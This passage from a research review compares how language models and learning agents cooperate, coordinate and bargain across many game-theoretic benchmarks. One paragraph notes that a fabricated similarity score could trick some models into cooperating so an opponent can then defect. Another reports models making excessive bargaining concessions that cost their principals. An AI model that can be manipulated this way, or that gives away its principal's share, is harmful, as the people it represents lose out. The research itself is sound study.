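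In the version of Chicken tested, each driver loses 10 points in a crash. If only one driver yields, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. Selfish players in the symmetric equilibrium yield 90 percent of the time, and most of the models yielded about that often when the prompt didn't mention similarity. The *homo moralis* formula raises the equilibrium rate to about 97 percent at 50 percent similarity and to 100 percent for exact copies, so always yielding is close to the right answer at high similarity scores. At 0 percent, however, Gemma 4 always went straight. The rationale for going straight is that a completely different driver will do the opposite, but both drivers see the same score, so two copies of Gemma 4 would crash every time.

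Changing the payoffs gives better evidence that the models were calculating. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 points to what each player receives if the other cooperates, the threshold fell from 50 to 20 percent, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower scores, which a fixed habit could not produce. In their written reasoning in these experiments, the models also nearly always mentioned their own payoff and rarely mentioned the joint payoff. Their cooperation would therefore depend on believing that the partner was similar, since they had not become more generous.

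That belief is easy to manipulate. Gemini and Claude responded to the similarity score even when they were told it came from dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. An opponent that could present a false score could get these agents to cooperate and then defect against them. Wording also mattered. When the prompt described how *different* the players were, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at 0 percent difference.

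### A story around the payoffs

The way a game is described can affect play even when the payoffs stay the same. Phelps and Russell describe an early test by Lorè and Heydari (2023), who placed four two-player games in stories about business leaders, environmental talks, rival colleagues and friends. The story strongly affected GPT-3.5's choices. GPT-4's choices depended mostly on the structure of the game, except in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it almost always cooperated in the story about friends and almost never in the others.

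Newer models still differ in how much the story affects them. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoralSim, which places a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game in stories where cooperating is the ethical choice. The players are business partners who have promised to report their earnings truthfully, AI companies that could violate users' privacy, or manufacturers that could pollute. The prompts give the models no explicit goal.

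All nine models cooperated more when given a moral story than when given a neutral description. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20 to 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 34 to 56, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 1 to 15 and Qwen3-235B's from 0 to 8. The models' own payoffs necessarily fell, because the opponents in these tests either always cooperated or always defected, so a model could never gain by cooperating.

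The structure of the game still mattered, as every model cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game. Part of the gap may come from the public goods game allowing partial contributions, but for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 the gap hardly changed when the researchers counted only full contributions. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning changed cooperation by only 1.8 percentage points on average in the two models tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The large effect of the stories therefore probably came from their content rather than their exact wording.

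Most models behaved best in the story about business partners, where cheating harms the other player, and worst in the one about privacy, where it harms outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest the relationship between the players explains this, since the companies in the other two stories are competitors. GPT-4's loyalty to a friend fits this explanation. In all three stories, however, cooperating with the other player is also the ethical choice. A story about price fixing, in which cooperating with the other player harms buyers, would show whether a moral framing makes a model more ethical or only more loyal to the other player.

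## Tests of existing models across many games

Researchers can have released models each play many games, without changing the models first. If cooperative habits carry over badly, the models that cooperate most in social dilemmas should do worse in coordination, bargaining or zero-sum games. Three studies from 2026 partly test this prediction. The newest models they tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were available by April 2026, so the scores are for older models than those in use at the end of that year.

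### Ten-round games without a story

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, making 826,990 decisions in total. The prompts described the payoffs in plain sentences and labeled the actions with random letters. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts included this number.

Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in other kinds of game, with coordination scores from 0.62 to 0.85 and competitiveness index scores from 0.28 to 0.38. Affonso concludes that the models have converged on competitive rationality but diverged on cooperation. If so, the cooperative models do almost as well as the others in competitive games.

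These scores are too coarse to show whether cooperation carries over correctly. The coordination score is the share of rounds in which the two players' choices match. Two players who both hunt hare get the same score as two who both hunt stag, so the score misses the most important difference in a Stag Hunt. Affonso also counts matching pennies as a coordination game, although one of its players wants the choices to differ. In the auctions, Affonso records the size and spread of the bids, which don't show how much the models won.

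The cooperation rate also pools ten games, including four Prisoner's Dilemmas and three public goods games. In all four Prisoner's Dilemmas, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating with a defector, but the score for defecting against a cooperator ranges from 4 to 7. When that score is 7, two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 points each, more than the 3 each earns if both always cooperate.

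The models also faced different opponents. The nine frontier models played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination of game and program. The 16 others, mostly cheaper models, had five trials per combination and also played each other. The difference in opponents affects comparisons such as the one between Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated 39.8 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku's opponents had cooperated in half of the preceding rounds, and Opus's in 72 percent. If Opus's opponents had also cooperated half the time, and Opus had still cooperated in every first round and responded to each later move as it actually did, it would have cooperated only about 54 percent of the time. Opus may have caused some of its opponents' cooperation, since tit-for-tat returns cooperation, but the published gap of 32 points probably overstates the difference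 between the two models.

Cooperation also changed greatly between model generations. It fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, both small OpenAI models, and rose from 8.3 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A principal who replaces an agent's model with its successor could therefore get an agent that negotiates very differently, and scores from early 2026 do not reliably predict how later models will behave.

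### Reciprocity and the last round

A model's response to its opponent's last move is a better indicator of its disposition than its overall cooperation rate. The table gives cooperation rates for five of Affonso's models. The first two columns cover all rounds after the first.

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
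| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 5% | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 9% | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 3% | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 2% | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a selfish player should defect in it. People cooperate in only about 10 to 20 percent of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round, and GPT-4.1 hardly ever did. Both had cooperated about half the time in the round before, as a selfish player would to keep its partner cooperating until the end.

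Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not reason backwards from the last round. Concern for the other player's payoff doesn't fit their behaviour well. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma used here (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), an agent must value the other player's payoff more than 2/3 as much as its own to cooperate with a cooperator in the last round, but only more than 1/4 as much to cooperate with a defector. An agent that cared enough to do the first would therefore also do the second, but Opus cooperated only 5 percent of the time after a defection.

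Tit-for-tat fits better. The rule doesn't depend on the round number, so an agent that follows it keeps cooperating with a cooperative partner to the end. However, the 5 percent covers all rounds, and a caring agent might punish defection early in the game to restore cooperation. Response rates for the last round alone would be a better test.

A principal loses little when its agent cooperates in the last round. Against an opponent that cooperates throughout, the agent earns 30 points over ten rounds, compared with 32 if it defects in the last. Against a program that cooperates unconditionally, an agent gives up much more by never defecting first, since constant defection would earn 50.

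### Demands in bargaining

Affonso also reports that models with high cooperation rates do not demand less in bargaining, which would mean that their cooperativeness doesn't carry over to negotiation. This claim is based on games between models, in which demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent of the total regardless of how cooperative the models were. But the four most cooperative models were among the nine that never played other models, so this evidence doesn't include them.

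The same paper also reports results from a simple bargaining game in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens. Both get what they asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 percent, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. If one player demands 36 and the other 50, 14 tokens go to nobody. A low demand makes sense against a greedy partner but loses the principal money against a fair one. These figures suggest the same excessive concessions seen in the negotiation benchmarks, so the claim that cooperation and bargaining are unrelated is doubtful.

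### High-stakes stories

Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models, all released by the end of 2025, on their 1,535 one-round scenarios about AI risks. The same model advised each side separately, without knowing what it had told the other. Its score is the share of scenarios in which the two pieces of advice led to the highest joint payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoff requires both sides to cooperate. In the game called Coordination, the two sides only have to match, and all matches are equally good.

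| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Bach or Stravinsky | Stag Hunt | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 68% | 70% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 44% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 40% | 31% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 57% | 85% | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 50% | 20% | 88% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 47% | 57% | 80% |

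Claude Opus 4.5 scored far above Gemini 3 Flash in the Prisoner's Dilemma but 15 points below it in the Stag Hunt. Opus told both sides to play safe in 19 percent of the Stag Hunts, and in most of its remaining failures it told one side to play safe and the other to take the risk. GPT-5.2 told both sides to play safe in 42 percent of the Stag Hunts and to take the risk in 31 percent. It probably recognised the game, because it named the right type for 96 percent of scenarios when the researchers asked.

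Opus's lower score in the Stag Hunt doesn't show a lack of concern for the other side. In the Stag Hunt table used earlier, hunting stag alone helps a partner who hunts hare. Under the instructions for writing these scenarios, however, playing safe should give a player a higher payoff when the other player also plays safe, so taking the risk alone lowers both players' payoffs. An adviser that cared about both sides equally, and doubted that the other would take the risk, should therefore recommend playing safe.

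### Correlations between games

The correlations below were calculated for this report from the scores of all 15 models, to check whether models that cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma do worse in other games. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

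| Game compared with the Prisoner's Dilemma | Correlation across 15 models |
|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.54 |
| Chicken | 0.49 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 0.15 |
| Coordination | 0.04 |

None of the correlations is negative, so these scores give no sign that cooperative models play worse elsewhere. But with only 15 models, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.82 for the Stag Hunt and from −0.03 to 0.80 for Chicken. Leaving out two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B, raises the correlation for the Stag Hunt from 0.54 to 0.83. The intervals are also calculated as if the models were independent, although four belong to OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

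The two higher correlations are for the games with a cooperative action. The correlations are close to zero in Bach or Stravinsky and Coordination, where neither action is the cooperative one. A general tendency to choose whatever looks cooperative would produce this pattern, whether the tendency came from habit or from concern for the joint payoff.

The benchmark cannot show which of these it is, because it has no game in which the cooperative-looking action is usually bad for the pair. It leaves out defective coordination, Deadlock and matching pennies. Even in its Chicken scenarios, mutual yielding is rarely worse for the pair than one-sided yielding. A model that chooses C almost regardless of the game, a habit Tennant and colleagues found, would score very well on this benchmark.

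A correlation across models also cannot show what training for cooperation does. The models differ in size, training data, reasoning ability and developer, and any of these could affect several scores at once. Qwen3 30B, for example, scored below average in all five games in the table, and a weak model like this raises the correlations regardless of how cooperative it is. A developer that trains its models to be careful when the stakes are high might raise their scores in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken without teaching them anything about cooperation. Measuring the effect of training requires testing the same model before and after it, as Jiao and colleagues did with their selfish model.

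### When the other side has a different adviser

All these scores come from games in which the same model advised both sides. Because the advice didn't depend on who was advising the other side, Cobben and colleagues could also calculate scores for pairs of different models. With these mixed pairs, the average score was 6 points lower. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 21 points overall and by 44 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

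Opus almost always recommended cooperation in that game, so nearly all of its failures in mixed pairs must have happened because the other model recommended defection. Opus's client would then have received the worst of the four payoffs in a little under half of these pairings. The benchmark records only that the pair missed the best joint outcome, but the client could reasonably complain of being exploited.

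Cobben and colleagues report that the better a model scored when playing a copy of itself, the more its score dropped when it played other models (a correlation of −0.98). Much of this is arithmetic, because a model that cooperates more than the rest will usually do worse with them than with its copy, and a model that cooperates less has little to lose.

The exception was Bach or Stravinsky, where mixed pairs scored 6 points higher than pairs of copies. Two copies of a model often both stuck to their own side's favourite option, which was less likely when the advisers were different models. GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from mixed pairings in this game.

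An assurance that the other side will cooperate can also help in one game and do harm in another. The researchers added several kinds of assurance to the prompts and tested six models. Telling each side that the other intended to choose the cooperative action, or had signed a contract to do so, raised the average score across all the games. In Chicken, however, a model that expected the other driver to swerve often went straight. Going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, but both sides had received the same assurance, so crashes rose from 6 percent of scenarios to 26 percent when the models were told of an intention and 38 percent when they were told of a contract.

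### One round, many rounds and the effect of a story

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) appears to contradict both of these studies. It tested six models on four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game in which an investor relies on a partner to share the returns. The models played each game once, with neutral names for the actions and an instruction to maximise their own points. Every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The models that defected included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had cooperated in 69 percent of its choices in Affonso's games.

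The results agree once the games are separated by whether they had a story and whether they were repeated. Cobben and colleagues also ran their scenarios as bare payoff tables, which allows a direct comparison between games with and without a story. The first two columns of the table below show how often both sides cooperated in their Prisoner's Dilemmas. The last column shows the share of cooperative choices in Affonso's ten cooperation games, so its percentages are best compared only with each other.

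| Model | One round, with a story | One round, payoffs only | Usually ten rounds, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 57% |

Almost all cooperation disappeared when games had one round and no story. Of the 14 models that Cobben and colleagues tested this way, 12 never cooperated. Adding a story or repeating the game can bring cooperation back, but which one works depends on the model. GPT-5 Mini cooperated in the stories and almost never in the repeated games, while Gemini 3 Flash did the reverse, so no single cooperativeness score could rank the two correctly in both settings.

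The stories may work because many of them describe harm to patients, workers or the public if both sides defect, while a bare payoff table leaves those people out. Cobben and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning of four models. When the pair reached the best joint outcome, reasoning about total welfare was 21 percentage points more common, reasoning about AI safety was 10 points more common, and reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 points less common. Even adding payoff numbers to the stories lowered the share of best joint outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points on average.

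Repetition works by giving selfish players a reason to cooperate. When Tewolde and colleagues added an 80 percent chance of another round with the same partner, the models' most common reasons for their choices were still their own payoffs and equilibrium play. The effect varied a great deal between the four dilemmas, although cooperation was a possible equilibrium in all of them. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 100 the payoff from universal cooperation, the models averaged:

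| Game | One round | Repeated with the same partner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 77 |
| Trust game | 9 | 89 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 6 | 36 |
| Public goods game | 3 | 33 |

The average was 59 for repeated play, but 32 or less when the models met new partners each round and could see only a record of those partners' past actions. The models could reciprocate with one partner in a familiar game, but much of this reciprocity did not carry over to changing partners or less familiar payoffs.

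### What the Stag Hunt adds

Removing the story made the Claude models cooperate more in the Stag Hunt. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 70 to 90 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 72 to 92, while both stopped cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is good play for a selfish agent that expects to meet one like itself, since mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the Stag Hunt. A habit of choosing the same action in every game could not produce this pattern. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 84 percent of cases in both games when they had stories, but without them it fell to 8 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 22 percent in the Stag Hunt.

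The small Llama 3.2 3B shows how misleading results from a single game can be. When given only the payoffs, it defected every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as a rational selfish player would. But it also matched itself every time in Coordination and failed every time in a game where one action is best for both players. The simplest explanation is that it nearly always chose the same letter.

GPT-4o's results are weak evidence that cooperative models play badly in other games, because some of its apparent cooperation may have been random play. It was the only model that often cooperated in the one-round dilemmas run by Tewolde and colleagues, and it earned the least in their Stag Hunt, with 3.25 points compared with 4.31 for the best model. However, its written reasoning shows that it sometimes identified the dominant action and then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". Random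 choices look cooperative in a game where everyone else defects, and they make coordination harder. GPT-5.2 almost always defected in the dilemmas but did only slightly better than GPT-4o in the Stag Hunt, with 3.42 points.

Another part of the same study, in which models could propose contracts with payments between players, provides better evidence of generosity that lowers a model's own score. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. The other models averaged between 1.26 and 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. But they ran each combination of models only three times, and Claude's average has a margin of error of 0.62, so its low score may be partly due to chance.

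### Unfamiliar partners and settings

Payoff tables test whether a model can adapt when the payoffs change. In most real situations, an agent also has to discover what its partners want and persuade them. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested these skills in a simulated world where agents act by describing their actions in words.

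The entrants wrote code that gave a language model features such as memory and planning steps, but they did not train models. The organisers then ran the code in situations the entrants had not seen. The five settings were choosing a pub with friends, haggling, forming a state, organising collective action by workers, and taking part in a reality show. In some tests, copies of the entrant's agent made up most of the group. In others, a single copy joined a group of the organisers' characters, who could be naively altruistic, stubborn or willing to cooperate only if others did.

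Some agents did moderately well at negotiating but struggled much more when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Being willing to cooperate is not enough in such settings. For example, a group of workers gains little when one member is ready to strike but the others stay at work.

The contest is a weaker test of excessive cooperation. Smith and colleagues chose situations in which an agent can do well only by finding gains for everyone, and they scored agents by how many group members ended up cooperating. An entrant who knew this could safely build an agent that always looked for a way to cooperate. The contest had no zero-sum settings and none in which the right choice was to refuse, so an agent could not lose points for cooperating when it should not have.

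## Working out which game is being played when payoffs are uncertain

In most of the experiments so far, the players could see the payoffs. Real situations don't come with a payoff table, and several tables may fit the same situation. Cobben and colleagues found that an AI risk fitted about three games on average. An agent that can play every game well may still cooperate when it shouldn't if it misjudges which game it is in.

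Game theorists model this problem as a Bayesian game. The player starts with a prior probability for each possible game. It then receives a signal, such as a rough estimate of a payoff, and updates those probabilities. It picks the action with the best average result across the games that are still possible. Even a player that follows the best available rule can sometimes cooperate where cooperation is wasteful.

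### A public goods game with an unknown multiplier

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, ran an early experiment of this kind with reinforcement-learning agents. Two players each hold 4 coins and choose whether to contribute them all or keep them. The game multiplies the contributions by a number f and divides the result equally between the players.

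A contributor gives up 4 coins and gets back 2f, so contributing pays the contributor only when f is above 2. The two players together get back 4f, so contributing raises the joint payoff whenever f is above 1. The value of f therefore determines what kind of game it is:

| f | Both contribute | One contributes, one keeps | Both keep | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 2 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 | Deadlock |
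| 1.0 | 4, 4 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 | Between Deadlock and the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.5 | 6, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3.5 | 14, 14 | 7, 11 | 4, 4 | Harmony Game |

The game with f = 0.5 is not zero-sum, though Orzan and colleagues call it fully competitive. The players have 8 coins between them if both keep their coins and 4 if both contribute them, so mutual defection gives them the highest combined payoff.

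The researchers trained a pool of ten agents by repeatedly drawing two of them and a value of f between 0.5 and 3.5, then having the pair play 200 rounds. In the uncertain version, each agent saw f plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and any reading below 0 became 0. The table shows how often the trained agents contributed. The last column is a separate calculation, not from the paper, of how often a selfish agent should contribute if it knows how f is drawn and how noisy the readings are.

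| f | Exact reading | Noisy reading | Noisy reading, intrinsic reward | Selfish Bayesian, noisy reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The figure of 0.78 with exact readings is surprising, because contributing costs the contributor a coin when f is 1.5. Agents that learned a separate value for each of the four games, without a neural network, learned to keep their coins in that game. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the many training games in which contributing paid may have influenced the network. If so, cooperation carried over from one game to its neighbours during training, which was correct if judged by joint payoff but wrong if judged by the agent's own payoff.

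### How much cooperation the noise should cost

The Bayesian column follows from the rule that a selfish agent should contribute only when its best estimate of f is above 2. Every f from 0.5 to 3.5 is equally likely, and the middle of that range is 2, so the best estimate is above 2 exactly when the agent's reading is. When f is 3.5, the reading is above 2 about 77 percent of the time.

The trained agents contributed at most about half as often as this. Averaged over the four games in the table, an agent that switched to the Bayesian rule would gain only about 0.02 coins a round from its own choices, but if both players switched, the pair would gain about 2 coins a round. The readings are so noisy that even a reading of 3.5 raises the best estimate of f only from 2 to about 2.26, so contributing after such a reading gains the agent about half a coin on average. The learning method may have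 missed such a small advantage.

An agent also could not avoid waste without losing some cooperation. With this much noise, any rule based on a single reading that made an agent contribute 98 percent of the time at f = 3.5 would also make it contribute at least 80 percent of the time at f = 0.5.

An agent that maximises the joint payoff should contribute whenever its best estimate of f is above 1. Even a reading of 0 leaves the estimate at about 1.5, so the agent should contribute at every reading and accept the waste when f is in fact 0.5 and each contribution costs the pair 2 coins. An agent with a prosocial weight of *a* should contribute when its estimate is above 2/(1 + *a*), so an agent with any weight above about a third should also contribute at every reading.

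In this game, a habit of always contributing is the best policy for joint payoff when an agent has only one reading. This depends on the prior. Contributing raises the joint payoff in five sixths of the range from which Orzan and colleagues drew f. If most of the possible games had been like Deadlock, the same habit would have been harmful.

Over 200 rounds, an agent with memory could do much better. If it contributes once and sees its partner's move, it can work out f from its own payoff. Contributing doesn't change its expected payoff in that round, because f averages 2 under this prior. Two players who both keep their coins get 4 each whatever f is, so they can't learn f from their payoffs. The trained agents could not use this method, because their choices depended only on the current reading and, in some versions, the partner's reputation.

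### Intrinsic rewards and reputation

The training reward was 90 percent intrinsic reward, which is the payoff an agent imagines it would get by playing against itself, and 10 percent actual payoff. This mix closely resembles the *homo moralis* formula with a degree of morality κ of 0.9, except that the imagined payoff is calculated as if the noisy reading were exact. A moralist that allowed for the noise would contribute at every reading, because an estimate of only 1.05 is enough for it to do so.

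With the intrinsic reward, the agents contributed about as often as the selfish Bayesian. Each pair earned about 7.6 more coins a round at f = 3.5 than pairs with noisy readings and no intrinsic reward, and about 1.2 more at f = 1.5. At f = 0.5, extra waste left each pair with about 0.9 fewer coins a round, a small loss compared with the combined gains at the other two values.

Orzan and colleagues also gave each agent a good or bad reputation that its partner could see. An agent earned a good reputation by contributing when its partner's reputation was good, or by keeping its coins when its partner's was bad. Reputations did not change when f was below 1. In some runs, part of the pool consisted of "steering agents", which did not learn. They contributed whenever their reading was at least 1 and their partner had a good reputation. These are the contribution rates with noisy readings:

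| f | Reputation | Reputation, half steering agents | Reputation, half steering agents, intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 3.5 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The combination in the last column distinguished the games best, with a gap of 0.76 between the highest and lowest f. No rule based on a single noisy reading could produce a gap above 0.55, so the agents must have got more information about f from the reputations. Reputations reflect a partner's earlier moves, but the simulation also used the true f to decide when to update them. Outside a simulation, this system could help agents work out which game they were in only if someone already knew.

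A follow-up paper, *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024), varied the agents' attitudes to risk. Each agent raised its return from the shared pot to a power β before adding the coins it had kept. A β below 1 is meant to represent risk aversion, and a β above 1 risk seeking. Risk-averse agents cooperated much less, with or without noise. With noise, risk-seeking agents cooperated more in games where keeping is the dominant action. This extra cooperation is good for the pair if f is above 1 and wasteful if f is below 1.

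The number β also changes how much an agent values shared coins when nothing is uncertain. Under the paper's condition, an agent with β above 2 prefers mutual contribution at f = 0.5, even though each player then gets 2 coins instead of 4. During training, the researchers applied β to the average return, so it did not measure aversion to variable results. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents that over- or undervalue the shared pot than about caution when the game is unknown.

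### Cooperating by default

Sometimes an agent knows the payoffs of a single round but not whether it will meet the same partner again. In evolutionary models of this problem by Delton and colleagues (2011) and Bear and Rand (2016), agents could evolve to cooperate by default even though some games lasted only one round, because the two possible mistakes reduce an agent's payoff by very different amounts.

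Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) for either one round or ten, and can't tell which. In a one-round game, cooperating earns 1 point less than defecting, whatever the partner does. In a ten-round game with a tit-for-tat partner, tit-for-tat earns 30 points and constant defection earns 13, so mistakenly defecting throughout loses 17 points. If every partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent should start by cooperating as long as more than one game in 18 lasts ten rounds.

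Bear and Rand also let agents give up some of their payoff to deliberate and find out which kind of game they were in. Evolution favoured only agents that always defected and agents that cooperated by default but defected when they deliberated and found that the game was one-shot. This resembles the human spillovers described earlier, where more reflective people carried over less from previous games.

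One objection is that cooperating is not always the right way to play a repeated game. If some partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, cooperation is the right default only when the share of repeated games multiplied by the share of tit-for-tat players exceeds 1/18. If no partners reciprocate, defection is the right default even when every game is repeated.

Deliberation could also make an agent more cooperative. If one game in 20 is repeated and every partner reciprocates, defection is the better default in this example. An agent that stops to think will sometimes discover that its game is repeated, in which case cooperating earns 17 points more than defecting. Whether a cooperative default is right therefore depends on the mix of games and partners.

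*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that much evolutionary work on cooperation leaves open whether players understand the game they are playing. In models where behaviour spreads culturally, players typically copy others who have earned more. Someone who understood the game would instead compare the payoffs of their own options. A default that spreads by copying may therefore suit only the games in which it spread.

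### What a partner's moves reveal

When an agent knows the payoffs, it can use its partner's moves to work out what the partner cares about. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent designed to do this, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It multiplies each other player's payoff by the probability it assigns to that player also being a Bayesian Reciprocator, then adds the result to its own payoff. The weight it gives a partner's payoff therefore rises towards 1 if it trusts the partner and falls towards 0 if it thinks the partner is selfish.

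In one example, a player can give up 1 point so that another player gains 3. The agent initially assigns a 50 percent probability to its partner being a reciprocator, 25 percent to it being selfish and 25 percent to it being an unconditional altruist. If the partner refuses to give, the probability that it is selfish rises to about 96 percent, given the error rate used in the main simulations. If the partner gives, the probability is about two thirds that it is a reciprocator and about one third that it is an altruist. A refusal is much weaker evidence of selfishness if the agent itself has just refused, because a reciprocator might refuse in return.

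The Bayesian Reciprocator played in simulations where every decision had new costs and benefits and the options had no labels. Neither a habit of choosing C nor tit-for-tat could help there, because no action was marked as cooperative. The Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times. It also outcompeted tit-for-tat and other well-known strategies in the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under most of the conditions tested.

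This is the clearest demonstration here that one disposition can lead players to cooperate correctly across many payoff tables. But only one player at a time decided in the varied games, so they included no simultaneous games such as the Stag Hunt or Chicken. The players also always knew the payoffs.

If the payoffs are uncertain too, the same move can have two explanations. Suppose that in the game Orzan and colleagues used, f is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3.5, and the partner knows which but the agent doesn't. The partner is equally likely to be selfish or to care about the joint payoff. A selfish partner contributes only when f is 3.5, while one that cares about the joint payoff always contributes.

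If the partner keeps its coins, the agent learns that the partner is selfish and f is 1.5. If the partner contributes, three combinations remain equally likely, and the probability that f is 3.5 rises only from one half to two thirds. An agent that was sure its partner was selfish would conclude from the contribution that f was 3.5, and would contribute too. If the partner was actually generous and f was 1.5, the agent would lose a coin every round. An agent that was sure its partner was generous would learn nothing about f from the contribution.

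Watching the partner make the same choice in more rounds doesn't help, because each explanation predicts that choice every time. The agent needs other evidence, such as its own payoffs or the partner's behaviour in a game whose payoffs it knows.

Other methods for learning about partners also take the payoffs as known. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studies players who move between a rich and a poor version of the Prisoner's Dilemma depending on how they treat a shared resource. The Bayesian player estimates how often its opponent cooperates after each kind of move in each version, then cooperates with the same probabilities. It competed well against many simpler strategies, but it could always see which version it was in.

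*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Its agents infer a partner's intentions from whether the partner chooses the cooperative action, and the partner's ability from whether the result matches the payoff table. Without a reliable table, an agent could not tell an incompetent partner from a game with lower payoffs.

Agents can also learn to identify partners without an explicit Bayesian calculation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that trained against a varied pool of opponents learned to recognise an opponent during play and adapt to it. When two such agents learned together, they came to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while agents that trained without the varied pool ended up defecting. The experiment varied only the opponents and kept the payoffs the same.

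### Learning the payoffs and the partner together

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026), copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, played five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky. The prompt left out the payoff table, and after each round, each agent saw only its own payoff with random noise added.

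In the most successful method, the agent repeatedly guesses its partner's strategy and its own payoff table, choosing guesses more often the better they fit the evidence. It then simulates future play and picks the strategy that does best. Near the end of games of at least 200 rounds, agents using this method without knowing the payoffs followed the intended cooperative pattern in 73 to 79 percent of rounds, compared with at least 99.5 percent when they knew the payoffs. Agents that chose directly, or that only predicted the partner's next move, followed the pattern in at most 15 percent of rounds when they didn't know the payoffs.

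Uncertain payoffs made cooperation harder but did not prevent it. However, the agents had a lot of help. The prompt included a description of the cooperative pattern and an instruction to expect their partner to follow it, and the list of payoff tables they considered always included the true one. They already knew which actions counted as cooperation and only had to work out how large its payoffs were.

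Nearly all the agents still settled on an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Bach or Stravinsky. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium could be mutual defection, so a stable result doesn't show that the agents had worked out the game. Kang's theory requires agents to learn only the payoffs that matter on the path they follow. Two agents that settle on defection early may never learn what cooperation would have earned them.

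### Whether language models respond to changed payoffs

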